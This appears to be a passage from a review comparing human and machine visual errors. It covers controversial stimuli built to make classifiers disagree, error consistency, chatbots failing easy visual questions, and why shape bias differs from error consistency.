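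The ranking doesn't show that architecture caused the differences. The CNNs and most of the vision transformers were trained only on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on far more data with a different objective. The vision transformer group also included EfficientNet, which is a CNN. The result matches the earlier finding that CLIP made the most humanlike errors, but it doesn't independently confirm that finding because both studies used the same human answers. Li and colleagues also found that error consistency with people stayed below about 0.45 on a different test, LAION-C.

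Under moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, but their errors became more individual as the distortion became severe. A person's own judgement is therefore a better guide to anticipating another person's mistakes on slightly foggy pictures than on barely recognizable ones. The same limit would apply to a model that failed exactly as people do.

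### Pictures that set two models against each other

Ordinary photographs are a weak test of whether a model categorizes images as people do, because good models and people agree on most of these photographs. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published an experiment with *controversial stimuli*, images designed to make two models disagree. They used the four adversarially trained networks from the earlier comparison with EVResNet50 as classifiers.

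They started with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, and searched for inputs that minimised

loss = −ln p₁(A) − ln p₂(B)

Here p₁(A) is the probability that one model assigns to class A, such as "lion", and p₂(B) is the probability that the other assigns to class B, such as "race car". If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is 2.31, so the search favours pictures on which both models are confident. The search tried batches of pictures and moved towards those with lower loss without using gradients, so misleading gradients could not affect it. Using BigGAN kept the pictures fairly natural, whereas earlier work that changed pixels directly had often produced pictures people couldn't recognize.

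For each combination of models and classes, Reznik and colleagues ran at least eight searches and kept the three most controversial pictures. This gave 1,008 pictures across six pairs of models and eight classes. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each picture by choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence.

Each classifier predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures built to make it disagree with another model. The majority answer among the other participants predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Unclear pictures can't explain the gap, because even when people were certain of their answer, the models agreed with them between 48.0% and 52.6% of the time.

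The test is severe because it leaves out every picture on which the two models agree, but this also limits what a score of 50% means. The models always gave opposite answers and participants had to choose one of those answers, so exactly one model matched each choice, and the average for a pair had to be 50% whatever people chose. Four models that agreed with people on nearly all ordinary photographs would also average 50% on such a test.

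The design allowed individual models to score above or below that average. When Reznik and colleagues simulated a model that classified as people do, it scored 85.5% to 87.9%, far above the rest. The four real models scored almost equally, so none reliably predicted people's choices when it disagreed with another.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that were not used to make the pictures, which gives a fairer estimate of the general gap. On average, these classifiers agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The 17 may share weaknesses with the four classifiers used to make the pictures, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably smaller. Among the 17, neither size nor accuracy under attack correlated significantly with agreement with people. Adversarial training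 can make a classifier robust to small changes in a photograph without making its boundaries between categories, such as lion and race car, match people's.

### Easy questions that the best models still get wrong

The models in these experiments are classifiers, and most are several years old. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 current chatbots that accept pictures, using 544 questions that most people can answer (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a group only if it answers consistently across variants and repeated tries.

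The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Much of this drop is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of being right each time, independently, would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to a user who needs every answer to be right.

Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the exam's questions (58%) include an image, so vision caused a disproportionate share of the failures. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. A model of the retina or V1 isn't an obvious remedy for either, since such models have mainly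 helped against noise and small adversarial attacks.

Like the controversial pictures, these questions come from a deliberate search for failures. At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only questions where a failure would look absurd. The test therefore shows that very capable models still make mistakes that few people would make, but not how often they make them in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026) aims to establish, independently of how models perform, that people can answer its 2,876 questions about pictures. It also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

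Some of the remaining differences may arise because models rely on different parts of an image than people do. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared scene descriptions by people and models, and its results suggest that recent models sometimes do this. The accurate networks in the IT study similarly responded to the background.

### Shape bias is not error consistency

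Biological priors might make a large model's mistakes more like people's, even where they don't improve its accuracy. The best evidence that a prior can change errors in this way comes from a small network, CORnet-S. When Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained it to resemble monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex, its errors on individual images became more like people's.

The evidence on larger models comes from other measures. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how well models agree with people about which item is the odd one out, and Gokce and colleagues measured brain alignment. Neither measure shows whether a model misclassifies the same pictures as people. Another study may show that a biological prior raises error consistency in a web-pretrained model, but these two do not.

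The developmental visual diet raised shape bias in nine architectures, including two vision transformers. Shape bias measures how often an observer follows shape, so an increase doesn't show that a model makes errors on the same pictures as people. Error consistency does depend on which pictures they get wrong. Suppose a person and a model each classify 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and each follows the shape on 90 and the texture on 10. Both have a shape bias of 90%, and if we count the shape as the right answer, each makes ten errors. Error consistency is zero if only one of those errors falls on the same picture, and 1 if all ten do.

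Shape bias and error consistency may still rise together. Ahlert and colleagues found strong correlations between behavioural measures, especially those based on the same pictures. Adversarial training also raised both shape bias and error consistency in the ResNet-50s that Geirhos and colleagues tested. A prior that increases shape bias is therefore worth testing for error consistency. The test should compare models of similar accuracy, include a control trained without the biological signal, and report the agreement between two people on the same pictures.
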